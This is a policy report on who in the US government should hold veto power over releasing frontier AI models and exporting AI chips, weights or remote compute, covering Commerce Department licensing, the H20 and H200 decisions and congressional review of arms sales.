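# Who should hold veto authority over deploying or transferring frontier AI systems

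## Which decisions about frontier AI could be vetoed, and what does a veto consist of?

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available, together with the large quantities of specialised chips needed to train and run them. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI hold the most advanced US models. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to a request. US companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips.

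A developer may want to put a new model on the market, or a chipmaker may want to sell to a buyer in China, while other people think the step too dangerous. A veto is the power to stop such a step in an individual case. US law gives someone that power over some of these steps but not others. There are four candidates to hold it. Two are Congress and the executive, meaning the president and the departments under the president. Congress could also give the power to an independent agency, whose heads the president may not dismiss at will, or leave it to a court, which rules on cases that other people bring.

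### The five decisions

Deployment means putting a model into use, either publicly or within the developer's own company. Transfer means supplying a foreign buyer or user with chips, model weights or remote access to computing power. These five decisions differ considerably in who makes them and whether anyone can reverse them.

| Decision | Who decides by default in the United States | Can anyone undo it? |
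|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The developer | Yes, if the weights stay on the developer's servers; no, if the developer publishes them |
| Using a model inside the company | The developer | The company can stop the use but keeps whatever the model has already produced |
| Exporting chips | The Commerce Department, for controlled chips | Future shipments only |
| Sending model weights abroad | The developer, in the ordinary case | No, once someone else holds a copy |
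| Granting remote access to computing power | The cloud provider, with a Commerce licence needed in some cases | Yes, though the customer keeps what it has already computed |

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can offer the model through a website or programming interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, which lets it restrict or switch off the model at any time. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release.

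Nobody can recall published weights, because anyone who downloads the file can copy it and run it on their own machines, with no connection for the developer to cut. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that developers can neither rescind access to published weights nor moderate what people do with them. Removing the file from a hosting site such as Hugging Face or releasing a corrected version doesn't help much, since people who already have the original can keep using it and pass it on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can also get past the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model (a further, much shorter round of training) or by jailbreaking it with prompts written to defeat its refusals. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already hosts thousands of variants of advanced models with every safeguard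 deliberately removed. OpenAI had the inability to recall weights in mind when it delayed an open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety testing. Its research head, Aidan Clark, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated," meaning retired from service, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

In the United States the developer decides on both kinds of release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). A clause in the order rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system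 for early government access*). The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Companies use their models well before they release them. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available for use only within the company that developed it. An earlier Apollo report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) concluded that governance of such use "appears absent". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, names two laws that now address it, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, but companies still decide for themselves whether to start using a model. Maheshwari and colleagues put the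 usual period of internal use at weeks or months. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a veto over release would have come at least six weeks after first use. A veto that late could still prevent harm the public might do with a model, but not damage the model might already have done inside the company, or the theft of its weights from there.

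The default is different for chips, because Congress has passed laws that require licences for many exports. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) traces the executive's authority to these laws, chiefly the Export Control Reform Act, which covers civilian goods with military uses. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated part of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, issues the licences for AI chips. It can block future shipments but has little control over chips already exported. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who found that sellers' assurances about Chinese customers are hard to verify and that chips can change hands once inside China. Still, the effects of a mistaken chip export are limited in a way that those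 of a mistaken weight release are not, because the number of exported chips is fixed and the chips age.

Sending weights to a foreign party raises the copying problem again, though with fewer copies at the start. A developer can delete weights stored on its own servers abroad, but not a file it has handed to a buyer. In January 2025 BIS placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control but left out openly published weights, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The control therefore did not cover publication, the one transfer that makes a model available to everyone. Four months later the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which stayed on the books, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed the export classification for model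 weights, in a rule that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) analyses. Other export rules, such as those on particular buyers, may still apply to a given transfer, but otherwise the developer decides.

Remote access means renting computing power over the internet. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. This is the easiest transfer to stop, because the provider can close the account, but doing so doesn't recover a model the customer has already trained and downloaded. In January 2026 BIS did not treat cloud computing services as exports. The House voted 369 to 22 that month to give it authority over them, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still before Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote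 Possibility?* (2026).

BIS then acted under its existing powers, with the aim of "further aligning" protections on remote access with those on physical shipment (BIS, 2026). Under the November rule, a chip exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after buying its chips may need a licence. For smaller amounts of computing, and for most other customers, the cloud provider can generally decide for itself.

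### Four forms of veto

Under prior approval, a company may not proceed until the holder of the veto agrees. Export licences work like this. The holder does not have to prove that a sale is dangerous. Unless the law sets a deadline, it can block the sale indefinitely by not answering.

Under a waiting period with a right to object, a party must announce its plan and wait a fixed number of days, after which it may proceed unless the veto holder has objected. The main US example is the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), which requires the executive to notify Congress of a large arms sale, usually 30 days before approving it. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would apply the same model to AI chips bound for adversary countries. The June 2026 order offers the government up to 30 days with a new AI model, but this notice is not a veto, because an official who finds something alarming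 can only ask the developer to hold back.

A court order is a judge's command to stop. A judge can issue one only after someone with a legal right to sue brings a case, identifies a law that the release or sale would break, and produces evidence. Courts can also review another veto holder's decision. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

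With withdrawal, the holder lets a deployment or transfer go ahead but keeps the power to end it. The November rule partly works this way, because data centres that already provided significant computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. The AI OVERWATCH Act would likewise cancel existing licences for the chips it covers. Withdrawal works for remote access and for models that stay on the developer's servers, and it lets the authority see how people actually use the system before deciding. Once weights are published, withdrawal is useless, as is a court order that arrives a week late, so a veto over publishing weights has to operate before release.

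Congress can also ban a whole class of exports in advance, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would do for the most powerful chips. Such a ban is not a veto in the sense used here, because it leaves no decision to make about individual exports.

### How a US bill becomes law

Congress must pass a law to create most of these powers, and under the AECA it must also pass one each time it wants to block a sale. A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which normally goes to a committee that may amend it, approve it or take no action. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes. A simple majority passes the bill, although in the Senate it usually takes 60 of the 100 members to end debate and reach that vote. The other chamber must then pass the same text before Congress sends the bill to the president (presentment). If the president signs the bill, it becomes law. If the president vetoes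 it (which is different from vetoing a chip sale), it becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber pass it again (an override). If the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents the president from returning it, in which case it dies. A joint resolution of disapproval, which Congress can use to block a single arms sale, must also pass both chambers and go to the president in the same way. The AI OVERWATCH Act passed the first of these votes on January 21, 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 to 2.

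### What happens if nobody acts

Every veto has a default rule, which determines the outcome when the holder does nothing. This rule probably matters as much as the choice of holder, because officials and legislators are too busy to give most cases their full attention.

In a hypothetical case, an American chipmaker wants to sell 10,000 AI chips to a data-centre company in a country under a US arms embargo, and submits the paperwork to the government on March 1. An official suspects that the buyer will pass some of the chips to the country's army. But the evidence is thin, the official has forty other files, and by March 31 nobody has decided whether to allow the sale.

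When a chipmaker's customer is under suspicion, the default rule determines who has to find the evidence and who bears the consequences if no one does. If the sale needs prior approval, the chips stay in the warehouse and the chipmaker loses money while it waits, so it has a strong incentive to find better information about its customer. If the chipmaker may ship after a 30-day waiting period unless an official objects, the official has to find the evidence within those 30 days.

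That burden depends on what it takes to object. If the official can block the sale with a signature, a default of "yes" may do little harm, provided that someone reviews the file in time. But if objecting takes a joint resolution of disapproval and the president wants the sale, Congress must override a presidential veto. With every member voting, that requires 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators, so 34 senators voting to sustain the veto are enough for the chip sale to proceed.

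If the default were reversed, no such chip sale could proceed unless Congress passed a law approving it. Even if the president supported the sale, the law would have to pass both chambers. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could block the sale. In practice, so could a Senate leader who never scheduled the vote.

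## How does the executive decide on transfers now, and how steady have its decisions been?

BIS licenses AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date, so the executive keeps this power until Congress passes another law. Officials decide individual applications through a procedure with fixed deadlines, but the president can change the policy they apply. Most of the important decisions on AI chips since January 2025 have been policy changes.

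### How BIS decides on a licence

A company that wants to export a controlled chip sends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) an application describing the chip, the buyer and the intended use. BIS considers how reliable each party is and any intelligence on them. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review any application. If the agencies disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees under rules set out in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*.

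| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS, which can approve the application, move to deny it or refer it to the other departments | 9 days |
| Review | Defense, Energy and State, which each recommend approval or denial | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, after considering the recommendations | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | A majority of the committee | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
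| Export Administration Review Board, under the Commerce Secretary | A majority of the board | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| President | The president | No deadline |

These periods add up to 90 days, the limit for BIS to settle an application or send it to the president. Cases can take longer because the limit doesn't count time when the applicant is answering questions, officials are checking on the buyer, or a foreign government is considering whether to give assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. A Senate-confirmed official has to request the first appeal, and the head of the department has to make the next two. A Defense Department analyst who distrusts a buyer can therefore get the case to the president only if the Secretary of Defense is willing to appeal twice.

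The chipmaker cannot ship until BIS agrees, but if Defense, Energy or State makes no recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats that department as having no objection. The regulation also requires 30 days' notice to congressional committees before BIS licenses certain goods for countries that the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism. The regulation names Iran, North Korea and Syria, but not China.

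The reviewing departments don't always see the information they need. Some officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that they had recommended denial just to start a dispute, because that gives them access to more information. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) also reports that Defense officials, while looking up precedents for other applications, found seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed to. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of them, and said these either repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the sale. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the other departments before removing conditions.

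A company that BIS refuses a licence can respond to the reasons and then appeal within the Commerce Department, but it has little recourse to the courts. People ordinarily use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a judge to overturn an agency's decision as unlawful or arbitrary, but ECRA exempts export-control decisions from that law's sections on judicial review, with narrow exceptions. A company could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution or gone beyond anything the statute allows, but those cases are much harder to win. Someone who thinks BIS should have refused a licence has even less recourse, because they have no application of their own to appeal.

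BIS also sets a review policy for each kind of export. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the facts of each application without a presumption either way. BIS can refuse under either policy, but the choice matters a great deal because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

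### The 2025 rule on chips and weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended licensing of advanced chips to most of the world and introduced the control on closed models' weights. The rule had large exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that companies from the United States and certain allied countries could export weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, regardless of how much computing their developers used to train them, so the rule would have covered fewer models as open models improved.

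Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule, so the requirements were still law. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

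Commerce did not submit the change to Congress, which had a formal way to object. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both chambers, which then have 60 days to disapprove it through special procedures. Commerce argued that its press release only described how it would use its discretion. A year after the press release, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that a blanket promise not to enforce a regulation is itself a rule, and that Commerce had to submit it.

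For 18 months, until BIS removed the control on weights, the law still required a licence, but officials had been told to ignore the requirement. This probably did little practical harm, since everyone in the industry knew about the press release. But it shows how easily the executive can give up a veto. It announced the change two days before most companies had to comply, without public comment or a vote.

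### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, with performance just low enough to avoid the export restrictions then in force. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale to China by informing Nvidia and AMD by letter that they now needed licences. In July it said it would allow sales again. In August the two companies agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales in China of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, an arrangement that TechTarget's *Trump fee for Nvidia, AMD China exports could face legal battle* calls unprecedented.

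The Chinese government then told domestic companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and hold out for something better. If so, the tactic worked. In December, eight months after the executive had barred the H20 as a security risk, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for a 25 percent cut.

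On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications to sell the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance to buyers in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year. The rule took effect the day it was published because the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS skip the usual public comment.

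To qualify for the easier review, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

- China's purchases of a chip may not exceed 50 percent of US sales, which BIS measures as the total computing power shipped to American customers since the chip's launch.
- Exports may not delay any order from a US customer or divert factory capacity from chips for the US market.
- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
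- An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS.

BIS's condition on weights brought back a small part of the control it had stopped enforcing in May, this time for models that Chinese companies train themselves. It's hard to see how BIS could detect a breach, because a data-centre customer can copy a file without anyone outside the building knowing.

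Khawam estimates that the cap would still let China acquire nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, roughly twice what Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026. The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, so a Chinese company could apply on easier terms for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Malaysia.

### The 25 percent payment

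The government collects its share of the export sale through an import tariff, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, and the January rule requires testing in the United States before they go to China. When the chips arrive for testing, the importer owes a 25 percent tariff under a presidential proclamation of January 14. Chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses are exempt.

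It isn't clear that the tariff is legal. The proclamation relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. A tariff on chips that enter the country only for a compulsory test and then leave looks more like a charge for permission to export. Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application (govinfo text), and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Defenders can answer that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, and that it might also fall on some chips for domestic use. The Congressional Research Service considers the question debatable and found no court decision on what the fee ban means. A former official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) called the authority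 for the earlier 15 percent deal "murky".

A court may never settle the matter, because the chipmakers that pay the 25 percent have the clearest right to sue and probably prefer paying to losing their licences.

### How sales stood in late 2026

BIS granted H200 licences in May 2026. But H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia said the licences had not generated much interest.

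Sales have been low in large part because of Chinese government restrictions. After the December announcement, the government told technology companies to pause their H200 orders. It later gave some of them conditional approval, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. US licensing terms also caused delays. The low sales are therefore poor evidence that the American conditions worked as a safeguard. China could relax its own limits at any time, and the January rule would then allow far larger shipments.

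Meanwhile, attention in Washington had turned to chips that reached China without a licence. Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that she had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang later conceded in 11 hours of testimony to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia had not known. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it.

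### The case for executive control

The executive's clearest advantage in this record is speed. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by sending letters. Congress was still debating the AI OVERWATCH Act in November 2026, ten months after a House committee approved it almost unanimously. If intelligence showed that a buyer was passing chips to an army, BIS could revoke the licence without notice.

The executive also has more information and more people to interpret it. BIS keeps classified reports on foreign buyers, and the Defense and Energy Departments can assess what a chip would contribute to a weapons programme. Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, but they could hardly do so for each of the 37,943 applications that BIS processed in 2023. Many of the decisions are also technical. The January rule separates chips by processing performance and memory bandwidth, and someone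 has to keep such thresholds up to date because companies can design chips to fit just under them, as Nvidia did with the H20. The Progressive Policy Institute describes licensing as a choice between lesser evils by officials who "rarely have all the information they'd like". That seems fair, and it is a reason to prefer decisions by people who do this work full time.

But this advantage is smaller than it could be. BIS's licensing arm had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications BIS processed rose 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. GAO also found that parts of the executive have trouble getting information that other parts hold.

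Supporters of executive control can also argue that it gives the public one person to blame. The president can settle any licensing dispute, whereas responsibility for a vote in Congress is spread across 535 members. Events in November 2026 give this argument some support. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came under pressure over export oversight, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to remove him. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized the Commerce Department, and AFP's *Political fallout widens in Nvidia spy scandal* (2026) calls this a rare rebuke of one cabinet department by another. Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate. But part of the pressure came from members of Congress demanding testimony and documents, and it came after the chips had reached China, when it could change later decisions but not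 recover the chips.

### David Sacks's argument for selling

The case for executive control doesn't depend on whether selling the H200 was wise, but the administration does have an argument for the sale. David Sacks, as the White House adviser on AI, argued that if the United States refuses to sell, Chinese AI companies will buy from Huawei and Cambricon, and the revenue will help those chipmakers catch up. If it sells, he argued, Chinese AI will run on American hardware and Washington will keep some leverage over it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a similar argument in the bureau's announcement of the January rule, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

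The argument assumes that China will let its companies become dependent, but so far China has been reluctant. Sacks himself has said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). The vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association told state media in January 2026 that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the refusal is a negotiating tactic, because Chinese AI companies are badly short of computing power. If McGuire is right, sales may still grow, but the Chinese government plans to rely on the chips only until China's own are good enough. Those sales would bring Nvidia revenue without giving Washington the lasting leverage that Sacks describes.

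### Security decisions as bargaining material

Before 2025, the United States held that national security export controls were not negotiable. Critics say the executive has abandoned this position. In September 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", and Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress should set the policy by law rather than leave it to talks with China and technology executives. A White House spokesperson replied that Democrats had "stood idly by" while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas, and said the Trump administration had the most rigorous export controls in modern history. The Biden administration did allow Nvidia to sell some chips in China.

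The sequence of decisions supports the critics. Kessler defended the January rule by arguing that controls should evolve with technology, which is a good reason to revisit a threshold every year or two. But that doesn't explain why policy on the H20 changed between April and July 2025, when the chip itself hadn't changed. The payments are even harder to explain on security grounds, because giving the Treasury 25 percent of a chip's price doesn't make the chip less useful to the Chinese army.

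A defender of the president could argue that this flexibility is the reason to leave the decision with the executive. Presidents trade one national interest against another all the time, and a chip restriction may be worth giving up for a concession elsewhere. But outsiders cannot tell a good trade from a bad one when the president doesn't have to state what the country received or what the security agencies advised. Foreign governments also learn that a refusal may be an opening offer, as China apparently did with the H20.

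The other main criticism is that BIS may be unable to enforce its own conditions. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security point out that, besides the problem of chips changing hands, the most likely buyers have documented relationships with China's military. The Defense Department lists Tencent, for instance, as a Chinese military company. McGuire goes further and argues that no policy can allow these sales, be enforceable and protect US security, and that the only sensible course is therefore to ban all AI chip exports to China.

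These objections would apply equally if Congress had approved the H200, and an executive that agreed with McGuire could impose the ban immediately. But they weaken the claim that licensing staff can manage the risk case by case. In 2023 BIS carried out 1,509 checks on how buyers used American goods, across all countries and all the kinds of product it controls. If several hundred thousand H200s were in Chinese data centres, BIS would have to rely mostly on certifications from the sellers.

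## How does Congress review a foreign arms sale, step by step?

The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) gives Congress a chance to vote on large weapons sales through a review procedure. The AI OVERWATCH Act would adapt that procedure for chips. Congress had no vote on the H20 or H200 licences.

A sale from July 2026 shows how the procedure works. Greece asked to buy 350 Switchblade 300s, small drones that circle an area until the operator picks a target and then fly into it. It also asked for some larger anti-tank drones, control units and training. The package would cost an estimated $80.1 million, according to the official notice on govinfo.

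### Why Congress created the review

In 1968 Congress gave the president authority to sell arms to foreign governments. The law required the State Department to report on significant arms exports twice a year, but Congress repealed that requirement in 1973, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports*. Meanwhile, Iran and the Gulf states were using oil money to place much larger orders, and members of Congress wanted to hear about these sales early enough to stop them.

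The result was the Nelson-Bingham amendment of 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* (2022) explains that it made the president notify Congress before offering to sell defense items worth $25 million or more. Congress then had 20 days to block the sale by a majority vote in each chamber. (Since 1986 it has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto.)

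In 1976 Congress renamed the law the Arms Export Control Act, extended the review period from 20 days to 30, added a lower threshold of $7 million for major weapons, and required notice of large sales by private companies. It did not give itself the power to block company sales until 1980. Senators seemed especially worried about Saudi Arabia and Iran, which were the subject of more than half of the 61 resolutions they introduced on September 7, 1976 alone.

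### Which sales go to Congress

A foreign government can buy American weapons in two ways. In a government-to-government sale, such as the Greek purchase, it buys from the US government, which usually gets the weapons from a manufacturer. In a direct commercial sale, it signs a contract with an American company, which needs an export licence from the State Department. Congress reviews a government-to-government sale before the executive issues a formal offer, and a commercial sale before the State Department issues the licence.

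Only sales above certain values go to Congress. The thresholds are higher and the review period is shorter for NATO, NATO member countries, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand.

| What the buyer wants | NATO and the five named allies: 15 days | All other buyers: 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Major defense equipment | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other defense articles and services | $100 million | $50 million |
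| Design and construction (government sales only) | $300 million | $200 million |
| Firearms (commercial sales only) | $1 million | $1 million |

Major defense equipment means weapons systems that cost more than $50 million to develop or more than $200 million to produce in total. The whole Greek package fell below the $100 million threshold, but the executive still had to notify Congress because the package included $32.1 million of major defense equipment.

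Commerce also licenses some military goods, and any major defense equipment among them goes through the same review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). Congress can therefore already vote on a few of the exports that Commerce licenses.

The executive asked Congress for higher thresholds in 2025 but has not obtained them. In April 2025, the White House's executive order *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability* directed officials to propose new figures to Congress. *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the secretaries of state and defense asked Congress to raise the $25 million threshold for NATO allies to at least $55 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* (2025) would roughly double every threshold in the table except the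 one for firearms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in July 2025 by 27 votes to 23, on party lines. As of June 2026, LegiList's tracking page, *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* (2025), listed no later action.

The House passed other arms-sale reforms that December in the annual defense bill, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *HFAC-Led Foreign Military Sales Reforms Pass in the NDAA* (2025) mentions no change to the thresholds. Legis1's summary of a May 2026 Congressional Research Service update gives the same figures as the table. The Greek notice suggests that the thresholds still applied in July, because the bill to change them would have exempted that sale.

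There is a reasonable case for raising the thresholds. The $14 million and $50 million figures date from 1981, and prices have more than tripled since then, so Congress now receives notice of sales that it would once have considered too small. For most countries, the bill's new figures would still be lower than the 1981 ones adjusted for inflation. For allies, whose thresholds date from 2002, the bill would raise the figures somewhat more than inflation alone would justify. Colby Goodman of Transparency International U.S., an anti-corruption group, told Shetty that the change wouldn't speed up sales, because most of the delay occurs within the executive branch.

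### Tiered review

Congress usually learns of a sale in private first. This practice dates to February 18, 1976, when Lieutenant General H. M. Fish, the head of the Pentagon's arms-sales agency, promised Senator Hubert Humphrey in a letter that Congress would receive preliminary, classified notice of major sales. Under the current process, which the State Department set up in 2012 and calls tiered review, the department tells the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee about a proposed sale 20 to 40 days before formal notification, depending on the weapon and the buyer. If the department followed this schedule for Greece, the committees heard about the drones between June 6 and June 26.

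For commercial sales, the committees can see the paperwork even earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department sends them the company's licence application as soon as it arrives, which it doesn't do for government sales.

During tiered review, members can ask questions and request changes. Tina Kaidanow, then an acting assistant secretary of state, told a House subcommittee in 2017 that confidentiality protects relations with the buyer. If a senator doubts that a government will use a missile responsibly, officials can negotiate conditions or drop the sale without publicly embarrassing that government.

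A dissatisfied committee leader can place a hold, and the State Department then generally delays formal notification. But tiered review is a custom, so the department can go ahead anyway, as it did in January 2026 with $6 billion in sales to Israel, according to *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* (Abramson and Klare, 2026).

### Formal notification

The legal procedure begins when the executive sends a numbered notice to the Speaker of the House and the two committees. The law gives this duty to the president, who has delegated it. A Defense Department agency used to send the notices for government sales, but in February 2026 an executive order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Federal Register, 2026), made the Secretary of State responsible for them. The order did not change the thresholds or review periods.

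By this point the executive has decided it wants to make the sale. In the notice, it identifies the buyer, the weapons and the price, and explains why the sale is in the American interest. It must also describe how sensitive the technology is. In the Greek case, officials wrote that an advanced adversary could use knowledge of the drones to develop countermeasures, but that Greece could protect the technology about as well as the United States does.

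If the sale is to a Middle Eastern country other than Israel, the executive must also determine that it won't harm Israel's military advantage over its neighbours.

Either committee can request much more information about a government sale. The U.S. Code lists 16 further items that the executive must then supply, including whether the sale could contribute to an arms race or make a conflict more likely, how it would change the region's military balance, and whether the buyer could get similar weapons elsewhere. The list for a commercial sale is much shorter and mainly covers the weapon's capabilities, the number of Americans needed in the buyer's country, and the effect on arms control.

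Most of this information becomes public. The law requires the executive to publish the unclassified text of each notice in the Federal Register, but it can publish several at once. In February 2026, the State Department (2026) published 49 letters about proposed commercial licences together. The chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee also has notices of government sales printed in the Congressional Record, the official journal of Congress. Any senator can read a classified annex in the committee's office.

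### The review period

The executive must now wait. Congress received the Greek notice on July 16, so the 15 days ended on July 31. The period was 30 days for a $230 million package of support for India's howitzers. The executive notified Congress of that package on May 18, according to the Congressional Record (2026), so the period ended on June 17. The start date isn't entirely clear, because the AECA counts from the day Congress receives the notice, but the Congressional Research Service says the Senate's period seems to start when the notice is printed in the Congressional Record. On that reading, senators had until August 6 to consider the Greek sale.

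The review period is counted in calendar days and keeps running when Congress is in recess. If the executive notified Congress on August 1 of a sale with a 30-day review period, and both chambers were away until September, the period would end before either could vote.

To block a sale within the review period, Congress has to enact a joint resolution of disapproval, not just pass one, which leaves very little time in a 15-day review. Suppose a senator had introduced a resolution against the Greek sale on July 16, and both chambers had passed it and sent it to the president on July 22. The president would have had until August 3 to sign or veto it, three days after the end of the review period, counted from receipt of the notification. A president who wanted the sale could have waited for the period to end. A 30-day review may leave time for a veto and an override, but only if Congress starts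 almost at once.

### How the Senate and House take up a resolution

Any senator can introduce a joint resolution of disapproval, and special rules let its supporters bring it to a vote even if Senate leaders don't want one.

1. The Foreign Relations Committee has 10 calendar days to report on the resolution, not counting certain adjournments. For government sales to NATO and the named allies, the limit is five days.
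2. If the committee misses this deadline, a senator who supports the resolution can move to discharge it, which means taking it away from the committee. The motion is privileged, so it takes priority over ordinary business. Senators may debate it for one hour and may not amend it.
3. A senator can then move to begin considering the resolution, and this motion is privileged too.
4. The Senate debates the resolution for at most 10 hours, without amendments, and votes.

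Because the rules limit debate, a simple majority is enough at each step, without the usual 60 votes.

The House has only part of this procedure. Once its Foreign Affairs Committee reports a resolution, a motion to consider it is "highly privileged" and can come to the floor ahead of most other business. But the AECA has no discharge provision for the House, so the privilege never applies if the committee doesn't report the resolution. A committee chair who supports the sale can usually stop a resolution by not scheduling it.

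House members can try to bypass the committee with a discharge petition, which is available for bills generally. A petition needs 218 signatures, a majority of the full House, and members can't file one until the measure has been in committee for 30 legislative days. Legislative days are normally days when the House meets, so a 30-day review would almost always end before members could file.

The majority party's leaders keep considerable control even after the committee reports a resolution. The AECA allows floor amendments, but in current practice the House would probably first adopt a special rule to limit debate and exclude them. That rule would come from the Rules Committee, which the leadership largely controls.

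### From the contract to delivery

If Congress hasn't enacted a resolution by the end of the period, the executive may conclude the sale. For Greece, the executive issues a Letter of Offer and Acceptance, which becomes the contract when the Greek government signs it. In a commercial sale, the State Department issues the export licence and the company can ship.

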